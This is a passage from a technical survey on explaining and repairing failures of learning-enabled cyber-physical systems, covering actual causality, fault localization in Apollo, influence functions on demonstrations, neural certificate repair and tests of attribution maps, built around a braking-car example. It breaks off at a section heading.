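The braking car coasts for seven half-second steps before its controller brakes. Braking in any two of those steps would have prevented the crash, but braking in only one would not. Each of the 21 possible pairs is therefore an actual cause, and each step has a responsibility of 1/2. Listing the pairs describes the crash better than ranking the steps does, because it shows that the steps are interchangeable and that two of them had to change.

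### Which obstacles explain the crash?

In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) look for sufficient explanations of crashes in a simulator. A neural network uses lidar scans to control a car's steering and acceleration on a track with round obstacles. The causal model has one variable for each obstacle, which is 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if the researchers have removed it. The outcome variable is 1 if the same crash happens.

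They point out that an explanation can easily describe a different crash from the one it is meant to explain. They therefore keep the shape of the track fixed and allow only obstacles that the car had observed before it crashed, since obstacles further along the track cannot have influenced the crash. They also require the car to hit the same obstacle as before. In one example, the car still crashed after they removed an obstacle, but it was a different crash, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original one.

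The simplest algorithm tries every subset of the observed obstacles and returns the smallest one that reproduces the crash. With n observed obstacles, this takes 2ⁿ simulations.

A guided algorithm is designed to use fewer simulations. It first removes random groups of obstacles in 100, 200 or 300 simulations and uses the results to estimate each obstacle's responsibility for the crash. Then it starts with only the most responsible obstacle and adds the others in descending order of responsibility until the crash happens again. Finally, it can test all subsets of this group to find the smallest one that still produces the crash.

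Elimelech and colleagues tested both algorithms on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives medians, and the guided search includes the final step.

| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the smallest explanation | Simulations to try all subsets | Guided search, 100 samples | Guided search, 200 samples | Guided search, 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
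| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

Two or three obstacles were typically enough to reproduce a crash, and the guided search found explanations as small as those from the complete search. Elimelech and colleagues conclude that the guided search needs fewer simulations, but this is true only for the more crowded tracks. With six obstacles, the complete search, which tries all subsets, needed fewer simulations than any version of the guided search. With 15, the guided search needed about two thirds fewer than the complete search when it used 200 samples, but more when it used only 100.

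Without the final step, the guided search took only 105 to 109 simulations with 100 samples, but its explanations were much larger. With six obstacles, it typically kept five, which explains little. The ranking was a poor guide to the two obstacles that mattered.

### How far would an obstacle have had to move?

The ranking is poor partly because responsibility measures whether removing an obstacle changes the outcome, not whether the obstacle helps to reproduce it. In an example from Yaacov and colleagues, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are enough to cause a crash on an otherwise empty track. But on the full track, removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents this crash, so all five have a responsibility of 1. Obstacles 0 and 5 matter only in combination with others that are not in the explanation.

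Removing an obstacle is also a drastic change. Yaacov and colleagues instead move obstacles by random amounts and record how far the new arrangement is from the original. If d is the smallest distance that changes the outcome and involves moving a given obstacle, its responsibility is

1/(1 + d).

An obstacle that hardly has to move gets a value close to 1. In the example, the estimated values were 0.36 for obstacle 0, 0.38 for obstacle 5, 0.55 for obstacle 7, 0.90 for obstacle 8 and 0.66 for obstacle 9. The three obstacles in the explanation now rank highest. A small change might have been enough to avoid this crash, since d was only about 0.11 for obstacle 8, compared with 1.8 for obstacle 0.

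The researchers tested the new measure on 1,500 crashes from two driving simulators, with 10 to 14 obstacles in each. Trying every subset of the obstacles would take 1,024 to 16,384 simulations per crash. A search guided by distances consistently needed fewer simulations than one guided by removals. The algorithm returns a valid explanation even if the ranking is poor, so a better ranking only saves time.

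They also listed all the minimal explanations of each crash and measured how early each of two rankings covered them. The ranking based on distances did better in 74 of 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, and the two rankings tied in the remaining one.

An altered run counts as a different outcome even if the car hits another obstacle instead. A high responsibility therefore means that this crash would not have happened, but the car might still have hit something else.

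Both studies also take the controller as given and look for causes in its surroundings. For the braking car, the explanation would be the wall, which doesn't help an engineer who wants to improve the controller. On a crowded track, the explanations are more useful because they identify small groups of obstacles that the controller handles badly. Elimelech and colleagues suggest using these groups to generate new failures for testing.

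### Changing what the controller does

Engineers can rarely remove obstacles from a road, but they can change the controller. In *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) look for the parts of one component's behaviour that would have had to be different to prevent the failure. They examine only the component's inputs and outputs, so they don't need to understand its weights.

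The method divides the possible inputs and outputs into small ranges. It then replaces the component with a table that gives one output range for each cell, which is a combination of input ranges. If the table does not reproduce the violation, the method makes the ranges smaller.

Next, it repeatedly fills the table with random outputs and simulates the run, until the run meets the requirement. Most of these changes are unnecessary, so the method moves the outputs back towards their original values step by step, as long as the run still meets the requirement. In the cells that still differ at the end, the original outputs are the cause of the failure and the new outputs are a repair.

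Suppose a braking controller's cells are ten 10 m ranges of the gap to the wall, and the car either brakes fully or coasts in each. About 75% of random tables would stop the car before the wall, so the search would succeed almost immediately. Undoing the unnecessary changes would leave two extra ranges in which the car brakes, which could be any two of the seven ranges above 30 m.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley within 110 steps. Missing that deadline was the violation. The table had 252 cells, one for each combination of 18 position ranges and 14 velocity ranges, and each cell had 20 possible outputs. The method found three repairs, and the car met the deadline with each of them.

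In the repair that Lu and colleagues describe in detail, 153 of the 252 cells changed, which hardly narrows down the failure. At least 43 of those changes cannot have affected the repaired run, because a run that meets the deadline has at most 110 steps and so passes through at most 110 cells. The set of changes is therefore not a minimal cause, although Lu and colleagues give a proof that their method returns one. An engineer could shrink the set by first restoring every cell that the repaired run never visits.

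### When no repair turns up

If every random table fails, the cause may lie outside the component. Before drawing this conclusion, Lu and colleagues require

N = (1/p − 1) × z²

failures in a row, rounded up. Here p is the largest share of successful tables that they are willing to overlook, and z is 1.96 for a confidence of 95%. With p = 0.001, N is 3,838. After that many failures, they conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of all tables would meet the requirement. They take this as a sign that the cause probably lies in the environment, in another component or in several components together.

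The 95% applies only to the share of successful tables, not to the conclusion about the cause. The valley task has about 10³²⁸ possible tables, so even 0.1% of them would be about 10³²⁵ repairs. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a task requiring a precise series of actions may have many good controllers that random sampling would almost never find.

A successful repair can also mislead. In the earlier variant of the braking example, the sensor overstates the gap by 15 m. A controller that started braking at larger readings would have prevented that crash, so the method would identify the controller as the cause even though the sensor is faulty. Applying the method to each component would show where a change could have prevented the crash, but finding the defective component also requires knowing what each one was supposed to do.

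Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that a repair for one starting state may cause a violation from another. For example, the braking car could avoid its crash by braking between 100 m and 80 m from the wall. But if the table depends only on the gap, a car approaching at 10 m/s would then stop 90 m from the wall and stay there.

### Does the simulator need to be exact?

All of these methods rerun the failure in a simulator, and each has different requirements for it. Lu and colleagues assume an exact model without randomness. Elimelech and colleagues assume that only the surroundings vary between runs. Gajcin and Dusparic need to reproduce every random influence on the original run. Cheng and colleagues need to return the system to a chosen state, which they acknowledge may be impossible outside a simulator.

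A small error in the simulator can change the answer. Suppose the simulated brakes achieve 5 m/s² but the real ones achieve only 4.5 m/s². An extra 0.54 s of braking prevents the crash in the simulator, but the real car would still hit the wall at about 6 m/s.

An engineer can detect some errors in the simulation by replaying the failure unchanged. Here, the simulated impact would be at 10 m/s, whereas the real car would have recorded 11.4 m/s. But even a perfect match would confirm the simulation only for the recorded states, and an intervention takes the system into others. For example, if the car had braked earlier, a driver behind it might have reacted, but a replay that keeps the other cars on their recorded paths omits that reaction.

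It therefore helps to repeat the intervention with a range of plausible brake strengths, sensor errors and reactions by others. A minimal change is especially likely to fail this test, because anything smaller fails even in the original simulation. A full second of extra braking would have prevented the crash with either set of brakes. For this reason, ACTER favors alternatives that also work under other random influences, although the same simulator still generates those influences.

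The simulator doesn't have to be exact if the intervention works by a wide enough margin. If small adjustments to the simulator reverse the result, the engineer cannot tell whether the intervention would have prevented the real failure.

### When there are several minimal causes

Another objection is that minimal causes are often not unique. The braking car has 21, each a pair of half-second steps, and an algorithm that returns only one pair may give the false impression that the failure happened at those two steps. Which pair it returns could depend on a random sample or on the order in which it undoes changes.

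A crash can have several minimal explanations, however, and an engineer may want to know all of them. Yaacov and colleagues listed every minimal explanation for crashes with up to 14 obstacles. For larger problems, an engineer can repeat the search with different random samples and record which elements keep appearing. An obstacle that appears in every explanation is a much stronger finding than one that appears in only one.

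A tool that has to return a single answer needs a rule for choosing it, such as picking the latest, smallest or most reliable change. Its developers should state the rule with the answer, because different rules can lead to moments several seconds apart.

Looking for what the alternatives have in common can also help. All 21 pairs reduce the speed to below 17.3 m/s before the gap reaches 30 m, although no half-second step belongs to every pair. The crash therefore depended on the car's speed when the gap reached 30 m, and the controller's rule does not use speed.

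## How does a located failure lead to a diagnosis and a repair?

An engineer who knows that the braking car's controller ignores speed still has to decide what to change. Correcting the code is enough if a programmer wrote the 30 m rule, but if a network learned it, the engineer needs different training data or another round of training. RAPT suggests a type of failure to the operator, but a repair has to start from something more specific, such as a module, a broken part, a set of demonstrations or a region of states.

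### Finding the faulty module

Many driving systems have separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, and a mistake in one may first become visible in another. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, give an example from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. A car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake. The planning module seemed too cautious because it was reacting to a prediction that the other vehicle would move into the car's path. The fault was in the prediction module, where a filter wrongly discarded plausible paths of nearby vehicles.

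Their program, HINT, starts from the recording of a failed run:

1. It finds the violation interval, which is the period when the robustness of an STL rule is below zero.
2. A language model describes the scene, using the signals and an overhead picture of the traffic.
3. The language model proposes hypotheses about which module failed and picks the most promising one.
4. A prepared check tests whether that module's output fits its inputs, the behaviour of later modules, and the map and obstacles.
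5. The language model judges whether an abnormal output is the source of the failure, a consequence of an earlier fault, a reaction to one or unrelated. HINT drops hypotheses that the evidence contradicts and refines the others if necessary.

In the overtaking example, the planner's cautious behaviour is consistent with its inputs, but the predicted path does not match how the other vehicle moved. The fifth step is meant to keep HINT from attributing the failure to the planner just because the planner's behaviour looks wrong.

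The right module still leaves a lot to search, since Apollo's prediction module has over 29,000 lines of code. HINT therefore works out which tasks the module performed in the failed run and ignores the rest. For each task, it summarises what the design documents require and, separately, what the code does. It then calculates a suspicion score:

S = 1/N + (V − 1/N) × R(design) × R(code).

N is the number of tasks, and V, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest weighted disagreement between the two summaries. One R value measures how well the documents support one summary, and the other measures how completely HINT analysed the code for the other summary. With ten tasks, a disagreement of 0.9 gives a score of 0.9 if both summaries are fully reliable, but 0.5 if R(design) is 0.5.

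Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 63 faults they had put into Apollo, such as reversed conditions and wrong thresholds, and on nine real bugs from Apollo's history. HINT identified the right module for eight of the nine real bugs, but for only three when they left out the scene description. It also did better than two existing methods, one that reconstructs the causes of recorded accidents and one that flags any module whose output breaks a rule.

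The table shows how often the complete search found the faulty code. A class is a group of related functions. Claude Code, a general coding agent, used the same language model as HINT's main steps.

| Faults | Method | Right class in top five | Right function in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 inserted | Claude Code | 28.6% | 25.4% |
| | Claude Code with HINT's checks | 55.6% | 63.5% |
| | HINT | 66.7% | 81.0% |
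| 9 real | Claude Code | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| | Claude Code with HINT's checks | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| | HINT | 77.8% | 77.8% |

HINT leads seven to five on the nine real bugs, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for seven out of nine is 40% to 97%. The paper also gives two figures, 22.2% and 44.4%, for how often HINT ranked the right class first on these bugs. The inserted faults provide better evidence. On those, the checks alone nearly doubled Claude Code's score for classes.

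Narrowing the search to code that ran also seems to help. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the list of performed tasks with a general map of which functions call which, the right class was in the top five for only two of the nine real bugs, even though they supplied the right module. But HINT only produces a ranked list of suspected code locations, and the tests don't measure whether it helps developers repair the code faster.

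HINT assumes that one module is mainly at fault, and in the tests the failure followed the faulty behaviour within five seconds. It also needs modules with readable source code. If a single network turns camera images directly into steering, HINT has no code to compare with the design.

An upstream error can also be too subtle to fail any check, so that a later module is the first to look abnormal. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, therefore collect statistics over many tests. They add fog, noise or other disturbances to images and record which modules' outputs change more than they should. A test fails if any module deviates. If q(i) is the share of failed tests in which module i deviates, its attribution is

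α(i) = q(i) / sum over all modules j of q(j).

Suppose an object detector deviates in all 100 failed tests and a classifier that receives its output deviates in 50. Their attributions are 0.67 and 0.33, but the classifier needs no repair if it goes wrong only because the detector sends it badly cropped images. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their records show which modules fail together, not necessarily which module causes another to fail. Some of their published scores for a railway vision system are also hard to interpret. For changes in brightness, the scores of three of the system's six models add up to 1.05, although all six scores should add up to 1.

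### Which physical faults matter?

A system may have several broken parts, only some of which contributed to the violation. Standard model-based diagnosis looks for a minimal set of faults that is consistent with the observations, so it includes even broken parts that had nothing to do with the violation. *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations*, by Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, shows how to exclude such faults from the diagnosis.

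They describe the system with logical formulas that contain a true-or-false variable for each possible fault. Let M be this model, O the observations and D a set of faults consistent with them. A group of faults G within D is irrelevant if, for some selection O′ of the observations,

- M, O′ and the remaining faults D \ G can all be true together, and
- they still imply the violation.

The method has to select which observations to keep because some may depend directly on the removed faults. For example, if a sensor reading shows that a lamp is broken, considering what would have happened with a working lamp requires setting that reading aside.

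In one example, a power supply must keep an electrical line, called a bus, powered whenever generator 1 or generator 2 is on. Generator 1 is on and generator 2 is off, but the bus is dead. A sensor also shows that generator 2's circuit breaker is open when it should be closed. The standard diagnosis is that both generators' breakers are stuck open. Generator 2's breaker is irrelevant to the dead bus because generator 2 was off and could not have supplied it, so repairing only that breaker would leave the bus dead.

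Bozzano and colleagues tested their method on simulated power supplies with three to five generators. Between 76% and 80% of the standard diagnoses contained irrelevant faults, and the method removed an average of 1.6 to 3.7 faults from each of these. Preparing the calculation took up to 21 minutes, but each diagnosis then took at most 0.04 seconds, which is fast enough for use while a system runs. The tests included no repairs, so they don't show how much the shorter diagnoses would improve them.

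The method assumes that a system without faults always meets its requirement, which may not hold for a learned controller. In the original braking example, every part works as built and the car still crashes, so the method would return an empty set of faults. An engineer could add a fault called "brakes too late for its speed", but would then have to specify when the controller should have braked. The formulas also describe only a single moment, so they cannot yet express how late braking leads to a crash seconds later.

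### Tracing a failure to the training data

Many controllers learn by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. An engineer could look for bad demonstrations by removing them one at a time and retraining, but this would take a long time with hundreds of demonstrations. *IF-CPS* (Li, Li et al., 2026) instead uses influence functions, which estimate the effect of each demonstration without retraining.

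Let θ be the network's weights, ℓ(z, θ) its error on demonstration z, and Q(θ) a number that measures how bad the failure is. The influence of z is

I(z) = −∇Q(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. The gradient ∇ℓ describes how the error on z changes with the weights, H⁻¹ converts that gradient into a change in the trained weights, and ∇Q converts this change into an effect on the failure. A positive influence means that giving z more weight in training would make the failure worse.

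Suppose the braking controller has a single weight θ, the gap at which it brakes. It learned from five demonstrations, three in which drivers braked at 42 m and two in which they braked at 12 m. If the error for each demonstration is half the squared difference from θ, training sets θ to the average, 30 m. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 m, so let Q be the shortfall, 40 − θ. Then ∇Q is −1, H is 1 and ∇ℓ is θ − z, so the influence is θ − z. It is +18 for each demonstration at 12 m and −12 for each one at 42 m.

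Removing one of the late demonstrations should raise θ by about 3.6 m, to 33.6 m. Retraining would give 34.5 m, because the formula is an approximation. Removing both late demonstrations gives 42 m, and the car stops 2 m from the wall.

But the two late demonstrations may have been good, because their drivers needed only 10 m to stop if they were travelling at 10 m/s. The defect is that the controller cannot take speed into account, and removing good demonstrations only hides it. Influence scores also cover only the demonstrations in the training set. If that set contained no approach faster than 17 m/s, the scores would not show that faster approaches were missing.

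### Adapting influence to safety

Standard influence functions usually set Q to the network's error in copying an action. Li and colleagues add a version that measures safety. If g(x) is negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones, their safety loss is

Q = sum over all steps t of (1/β) log(1 + exp(βg(x(t)))).

When there are several constraints, they add up the losses. In the gradient of Q, each step has a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−βg)). The weight is close to 0 well inside the safe region, 1/2 at the boundary and close to 1 far beyond it. For the braking car, g is minus the gap. If β is 1 per metre, the weight is 0.00005 at a gap of 10 m and 0.27 at 1 m.

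The safety loss therefore concentrates on the last moments before the impact, when the car is already braking fully. The mistake came seconds earlier. Two other versions use the copying error and give more weight to early steps by multiplying step t by γᵗ, where γ is 0.99. One of them also takes into account how the closed loop amplifies disturbances. Its sensitivity at one step is

J(t) = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x).

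Here u is the controller's action. The first term is the direct effect of the current state on the next one, and the second is its effect through u. Multiplying these matrices from the start to step t shows how much a small initial disturbance may have grown by then, and the size of the product becomes an additional weight. If disturbances grow by 2% per step, step 50 has about 1.6 times the weight of the start, even after the discount. To explain a violation, it might be more useful to measure how much an error at step t grows from then until the violation.

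IF-CPS rescales the three scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them. To test it, Li and colleagues made 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the demonstrations faulty in six simulated systems. They measured how well each method ranked faulty demonstrations above good ones, again using ROC-AUC. In Pendulum, IF-CPS scored 1.00 with 5% and 10% faulty demonstrations, while standard influence functions scored 0.72 and 0.63. For a building's heating and cooling system with 10% faulty demonstrations, IF-CPS scored 0.92, compared with 0.50 for standard influence functions.

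The paper reports 18 wins, 2 ties and 4 losses for IF-CPS over all 24 combinations, although the averages in its table give 20, 3 and 1. Both counts use only three training runs per combination. Several results for a simulated drone are 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.47, as two perfect scores and one zero would produce. A fourth run could change such an average considerably.

They also found that demonstrations closer to the constraint boundary tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in Pendulum and between 0.18 and 0.41 in the other systems. The safety loss gives more weight to steps near the boundary by design, so this mostly confirms that the method works as intended. It does not show that those demonstrations caused the violations.

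Retraining is a more direct test. When 20 of the 100 demonstrations were faulty, removing the 30 with the highest scores eliminated 12 to 20 of the faulty ones, depending on the system. Removing 30 at random would eliminate six on average. In the three systems for which the paper shows trajectories, the retrained controllers behaved much more like the expert. The choice of demonstrations probably mattered, because random removal would leave the proportion of faulty ones about the same. However, Li and colleagues do not report results for controllers retrained after random removal.

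### Retraining where the controller goes wrong

Even with sound data, a controller may need more training in certain states. König and colleagues used VESPA's predecessor regions as starting points for retraining. In RICE, Cheng and colleagues restarted training from important steps as well as from the usual starting states. For the braking car, retraining could help only if it started from states before 3.0 s, the point of no return. RICE trains for reward, so a higher score after retraining may not mean fewer violations. A comparison with the same amount of training from random states in the same runs would test whether the choice of states helped.

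Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use a monitor's warnings to select states. They start with a learned controller and a learned barrier certificate B. In their version, B must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever B is not negative, it must also satisfy

dB/dt + B ≥ 0,

so that B may shrink towards zero but never cross it. Their monitor flags states that are unsafe, have a negative B or violate one of these conditions. The program then retrains the controller and the certificate together on the flagged states.

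For the braking car, a suitable certificate is B = d − v²/10, the gap that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. While the car coasts at 20 m/s, B falls by 20 m per second. The last condition fails once B drops below 20 m, which happens at a gap of 60 m, 2.0 s into the run and one second before the point of no return. After 3.0 s, B is negative.

The training procedure uses unsafe states, flagged starting states, and flagged states in which B is at least zero. For this run, it would use the states from 2.0 s to 3.0 s and those at the impact, but not those in between, when braking can no longer prevent the crash. A simpler monitor that flags only the collision would miss the one-second period in which different actions would have helped most.

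Yu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery drone that flies among 1,024 others. They also tested a predictive monitor, which estimates the time left until a violation, with three warning thresholds. The last column shows the average share of time the drone spent in unsafe states over 50 further runs.

| States used for retraining | Number of states | Time in unsafe states |
|---|---|---|
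| None (original controller) | – | 6.01% |
| From runs that became unsafe | 878 | 3.39% |
| Flagged by the certificate monitor | 548 | 0.87% |
| Flagged by the predictive monitor | 146 | 0.94% |
| Flagged by the predictive monitor | 355 | 1.33% |
| Flagged by the predictive monitor | 1,000 | 0.91% |

After retraining on 146 well-chosen states, the drone spent far less time in danger than after retraining on 878 states from failed runs, and using 1,000 flagged states made almost no further difference. More data from failed runs would therefore probably not have worked as well. But the comparison changes both the states and the use of the certificate, since retraining on the failed runs did not use it. Retraining with the certificate on 146 randomly chosen states would show how much of the improvement came from locating the failures.

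A flagged state may also reveal a mistake in the certificate rather than in the controller. Before the repair, the condition on dB/dt held only 45% of the time, although the drone was safe 94% of the time. After the repair, the condition held at least 90% of the time.

Retraining changes weights that the network uses in every state, so it can make the controller worse elsewhere. Yu and colleagues give no guarantee against this, although they did not observe it in their experiments. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check the certificate in every state the system might reach in the near future in a follow-up, *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. The check can trigger a failsafe before the system enters a region where the certificate is invalid, but it does not repair the controller.

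### Changing only one region

A repair can also leave the controller unchanged outside a chosen region. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, consider a system that has a valid certificate until a new obstacle appears. They draw a box around the obstacle with some room to spare. Outside the box, the original controller and certificate remain in use. Inside, the program tries three repairs, in order of increasing cost:

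1. It keeps the controller and recalculates only the last layer of the certificate, which is a linear programming problem.
2. It adjusts the controller and that layer together.
3. It retrains the controller and the whole certificate for the box.

Two certificates that are valid separately do not guarantee safety when the system moves between them. In this method, certificates are positive in unsafe states, and their values must remain at or below zero along every run from the permitted starting states. Let B be the original certificate, B′ the new one and α a positive scaling factor. The program calculates which states the system can be in just before and after it crosses the edge of the box, then checks that

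- on entry, α × (highest B′ after crossing) ≤ λ × (lowest B before crossing), and
- on exit, (highest B after crossing) ≤ αλ′ × (lowest B′ before crossing).

The constants λ and λ′ come from the two certificates and are between 0 and 1. Suppose both are 0.5. If B is at least −3 before entry and B′ is at most −1 after it, α must be at least 1.5. If B′ is at least −2 before exit and B is at most −2 after it, α can be at most 2. Any α from 1.5 to 2 then connects the certificates, and the whole system is provably safe. If no value works, the repair inside the box is not enough, even if the box is safe by itself.

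Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one at a time, to each of four simulated systems, and their method restored the guarantee every time. Retraining everything from scratch succeeded within the two-hour limit in only three cases, all with a single new obstacle. In those three, the local repair was 17.3 times faster on average. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers received 16.2% less reward on average than the originals, partly because avoiding obstacles can require detours.

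Most of this speed may come from reusing the old certificate, not from working in a small region. The cases that needed the third repair are a better comparison because the program also had to retrain the controller. For a car climbing out of a valley, retraining inside the box took 173 s, compared with 1,114 s for the whole system. For the pendulum, it took 637 s, while retraining the whole system failed. Restricting the region therefore seems to help even when the program must learn a new controller.

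The researchers also varied the size of the box around the third obstacle. The times do not include the final check at its edges.

| Size relative to the usual margin | Car in the valley | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Failed | Failed |
| 0.8 | 8.2 s | 10.5 s |
| 1.0 | 11.9 s | 14.5 s |
| 1.2 | 95.0 s | 159.8 s |
| 1.4 | 402.5 s (retraining only) | 862.6 s (retraining only) |

A small repair region can leave too little room to avoid the obstacle. If the braking car's repair region started 30 m from the wall, a car entering it at 20 m/s would crash whatever the new controller did. At that speed, the region has to start at least 40 m away, so a repair needs to cover states where the violation can still be avoided as well as those near the violation.

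The method receives the obstacle's position from the system's perception, so it doesn't have to find the obstacle. The method could not repair the braking car's 30 m rule until someone had worked out which states the rule makes dangerous. A defect this general may make much of the state space dangerous, as the 30 m rule does at high speed, and a local repair then loses much of its advantage over retraining the whole controller.

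## How can one test whether the location is right?

A repair in the wrong place can leave the defect in the controller, so an engineer needs to check a location before acting on it. Accurate warnings don't prove that the location is right. Suppose engineers recorded the braking car on two roads. On the road with a yellow line painted across it, the car approached the wall at 20 m/s and always crashed. On the road without a line, it approached at 15 m/s and always stopped. A monitor trained on these runs could learn to warn whenever its camera shows the line. It would be right in every run, and an attribution would correctly trace the warning to the line, but painting over the line would not prevent the crashes.

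The engineer therefore has to check both whether the monitor used the highlighted input and whether that input had anything to do with the crash. Researchers call an attribution faithful if it shows what the model used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several ways to measure faithfulness and notes that they are not equivalent.

In robot tasks, elapsed time is a likely correlate of failure, because failed runs last longer. Ahmed and colleagues compared their monitor with a rule that raises an alarm once a run has outlasted 95% of the successful ones. The rule's alarms came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while the monitor's came 10 to 28 steps after, so the monitor was not just measuring time. They also counted alarms that came before the failure, which could mean that a monitor responds to difficult runs rather than to mistakes. With OpenVLA, these made up 7% to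 21% of the alarms from one version of their monitor, compared with 29% to 38% on two of the three sets of tasks for a monitor that used all the activations. Such checks can rule out only the correlates that someone has thought of.

### Planting a fault in a known place

If engineers put a fault into a known channel at a known time, they can compare the map with the right answer. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), using artificial recordings of 50 channels and 50 time steps. They filled the channels with random signals and chose a block of readings to distinguish two classes, adding a constant to the block in one class and subtracting it in the other. They then applied ten attribution methods, including integrated gradients, to four kinds of neural network.

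The networks classified more than 95% of the recordings correctly, but most of the maps were poor. The attribution methods often found the right time steps but highlighted almost every channel in them. Suppose a fault affects one of a robot's 20 channels for ten steps, and the map highlights all 20 channels during those steps. The map includes all ten faulty readings, but they make up only 5% of the 200 readings highlighted. An engineer would know when the fault occurred but not which sensor to check. The quality of the maps depended more on the type of network than on the attribution method.

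Ismail and colleagues improved the maps by scoring times and channels separately. Their program hides one time step at a time and measures how much the whole map changes. At each step where the change is large, it then hides one channel at a time. A reading's final score is its time score multiplied by its channel score. For a recording with 50 steps and 20 channels, where five steps cause a large change, this takes 150 additional maps.

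More recent benchmarks add distractions. *AnchorMoE* (2026) uses four artificial datasets in which a 16-step pattern identifies the class of a 128-step recording. The datasets differ in which distractions accompany that pattern. This is closer to the yellow-line problem, where a monitor can use any of several signals.

The choice of planted signal can favour one method. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) presents a method that scores groups of channels over stretches of time, and tests it on patterns with the same structure. The paper acknowledges that this may have given the method an advantage. A network may also ignore part of a planted signal. If a reading jumps to a new level and stays there for 30 steps, the network may need only the jump. A map that correctly highlights only the jump will then appear to miss most of the signal.

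In a closed loop, the effects of a fault also spread to other channels. Suppose a controller correctly brakes when the gap reading falls to 45 m, but from 2.0 s the sensor overstates the gap by 15 m. If we run the simulation with and without the fault, only the gap readings differ until 2.75 s. Then the car without the fault brakes and the other does not, so their speeds differ too. A map that highlights the speed at 3.0 s marks a real effect of the fault, but not where it began. Comparing the two runs shows which readings the fault had affected at each moment. The recordings of Ismail and colleagues don't test how a map handles this spread, because a signal planted in one channel has no effect on the others.

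### Removing what the map highlights

Most recordings of real failures don't come with a known correct location, so researchers usually replace the highlighted readings with neutral values and measure how much the model's output changes. The monitor from the earlier attribution example calculates its danger score from speed v and gap d as v²/10 − d. At 20 m/s and a gap of 30 m, the score is 10. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of 10 m/s and 50 m, assigned 30 points to the speed and 20 to the gap. Replacing the speed with its baseline value lowers the score by 30, and replacing the gap lowers it by 20, which matches the attribution.

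The result depends on the replacement value. Many tests use zero, but a gap of zero puts the wall at the car's bumper, which would raise the danger score from 10 to 40.

Removal can also miss an important input if another input duplicates it. If the car has two distance sensors and the monitor uses the smaller reading, replacing one of them changes nothing, so the engineer would have to replace both.

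A simpler check is whether the attributions add up to the change in output. Integrated gradients always pass it, apart from rounding errors, so passing is weak evidence that the location is right. An attribution that gave all 50 points to the gap and none to the speed would also pass.

Replacing readings can also create combinations that never occurred in training, such as a car moving at full speed while its wheels are still. The output may then change because the input is unusual rather than because important information is missing. To avoid this, some researchers train a new model on the altered data. *AnchorMoE* keeps the 20% of time steps with the highest scores, hides the rest and measures a retrained model's accuracy. This shows whether those steps contain enough information to make the prediction, but the original model may have used other steps.

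One would expect a map that passes the removal test to match the planted location as well. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, found that often it does not. They planted signals in noisy recordings of 150 steps and trained networks to distinguish two classes, for example weak waves from waves twice as strong. For the removal test, they calculated

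D = (1/m) × sum over i = 1, …, m of [p_low(i) − p_high(i)].

Here p_low(i) is the network's confidence after the i readings with the lowest attributions are replaced, and p_high(i) is the same for the i readings with the highest. D is positive if replacing the readings with the highest attributions lowers confidence more than replacing those with the lowest. The table shows the results for one network, with random noise as the replacement. The match with the planted location is 0 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one.

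| Attribution method | Match, weak waves | Match, strong waves | D, weak waves | D, strong waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| Hiding one part at a time | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

All three methods located the strong waves better than the weak ones but scored higher on the removal test for the weak ones. Averaged over networks and methods, the maps located the stronger or longer signal better in seven of eight datasets, but removal-test scores were higher for the weaker or shorter signal in six. For individual recordings, the average rank correlation between location accuracy and removal-test score was between −0.18 and 0.29.

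Ismail and colleagues had found a similar conflict. In most cases, the attribution methods whose highlighted readings caused the steepest drop in accuracy were the worst at finding the planted signals.

Baer and colleagues used simple artificial signals with only one channel, so the disagreement may be smaller or larger in a robot. But the disagreement shows that an average over all runs can hide a weakness. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported that removal tests can favour one class. For a safety monitor, the classes are failed and successful runs. Engineers mostly need maps of the failed runs, so they should test those maps separately.

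A perfect result on the removal test would not reveal the problem with the yellow line. The warning disappears when the engineer removes the line from the image and stays when the engineer removes everything else. This correctly shows that the monitor uses the line, but not why the car crashes.

### Randomising the model

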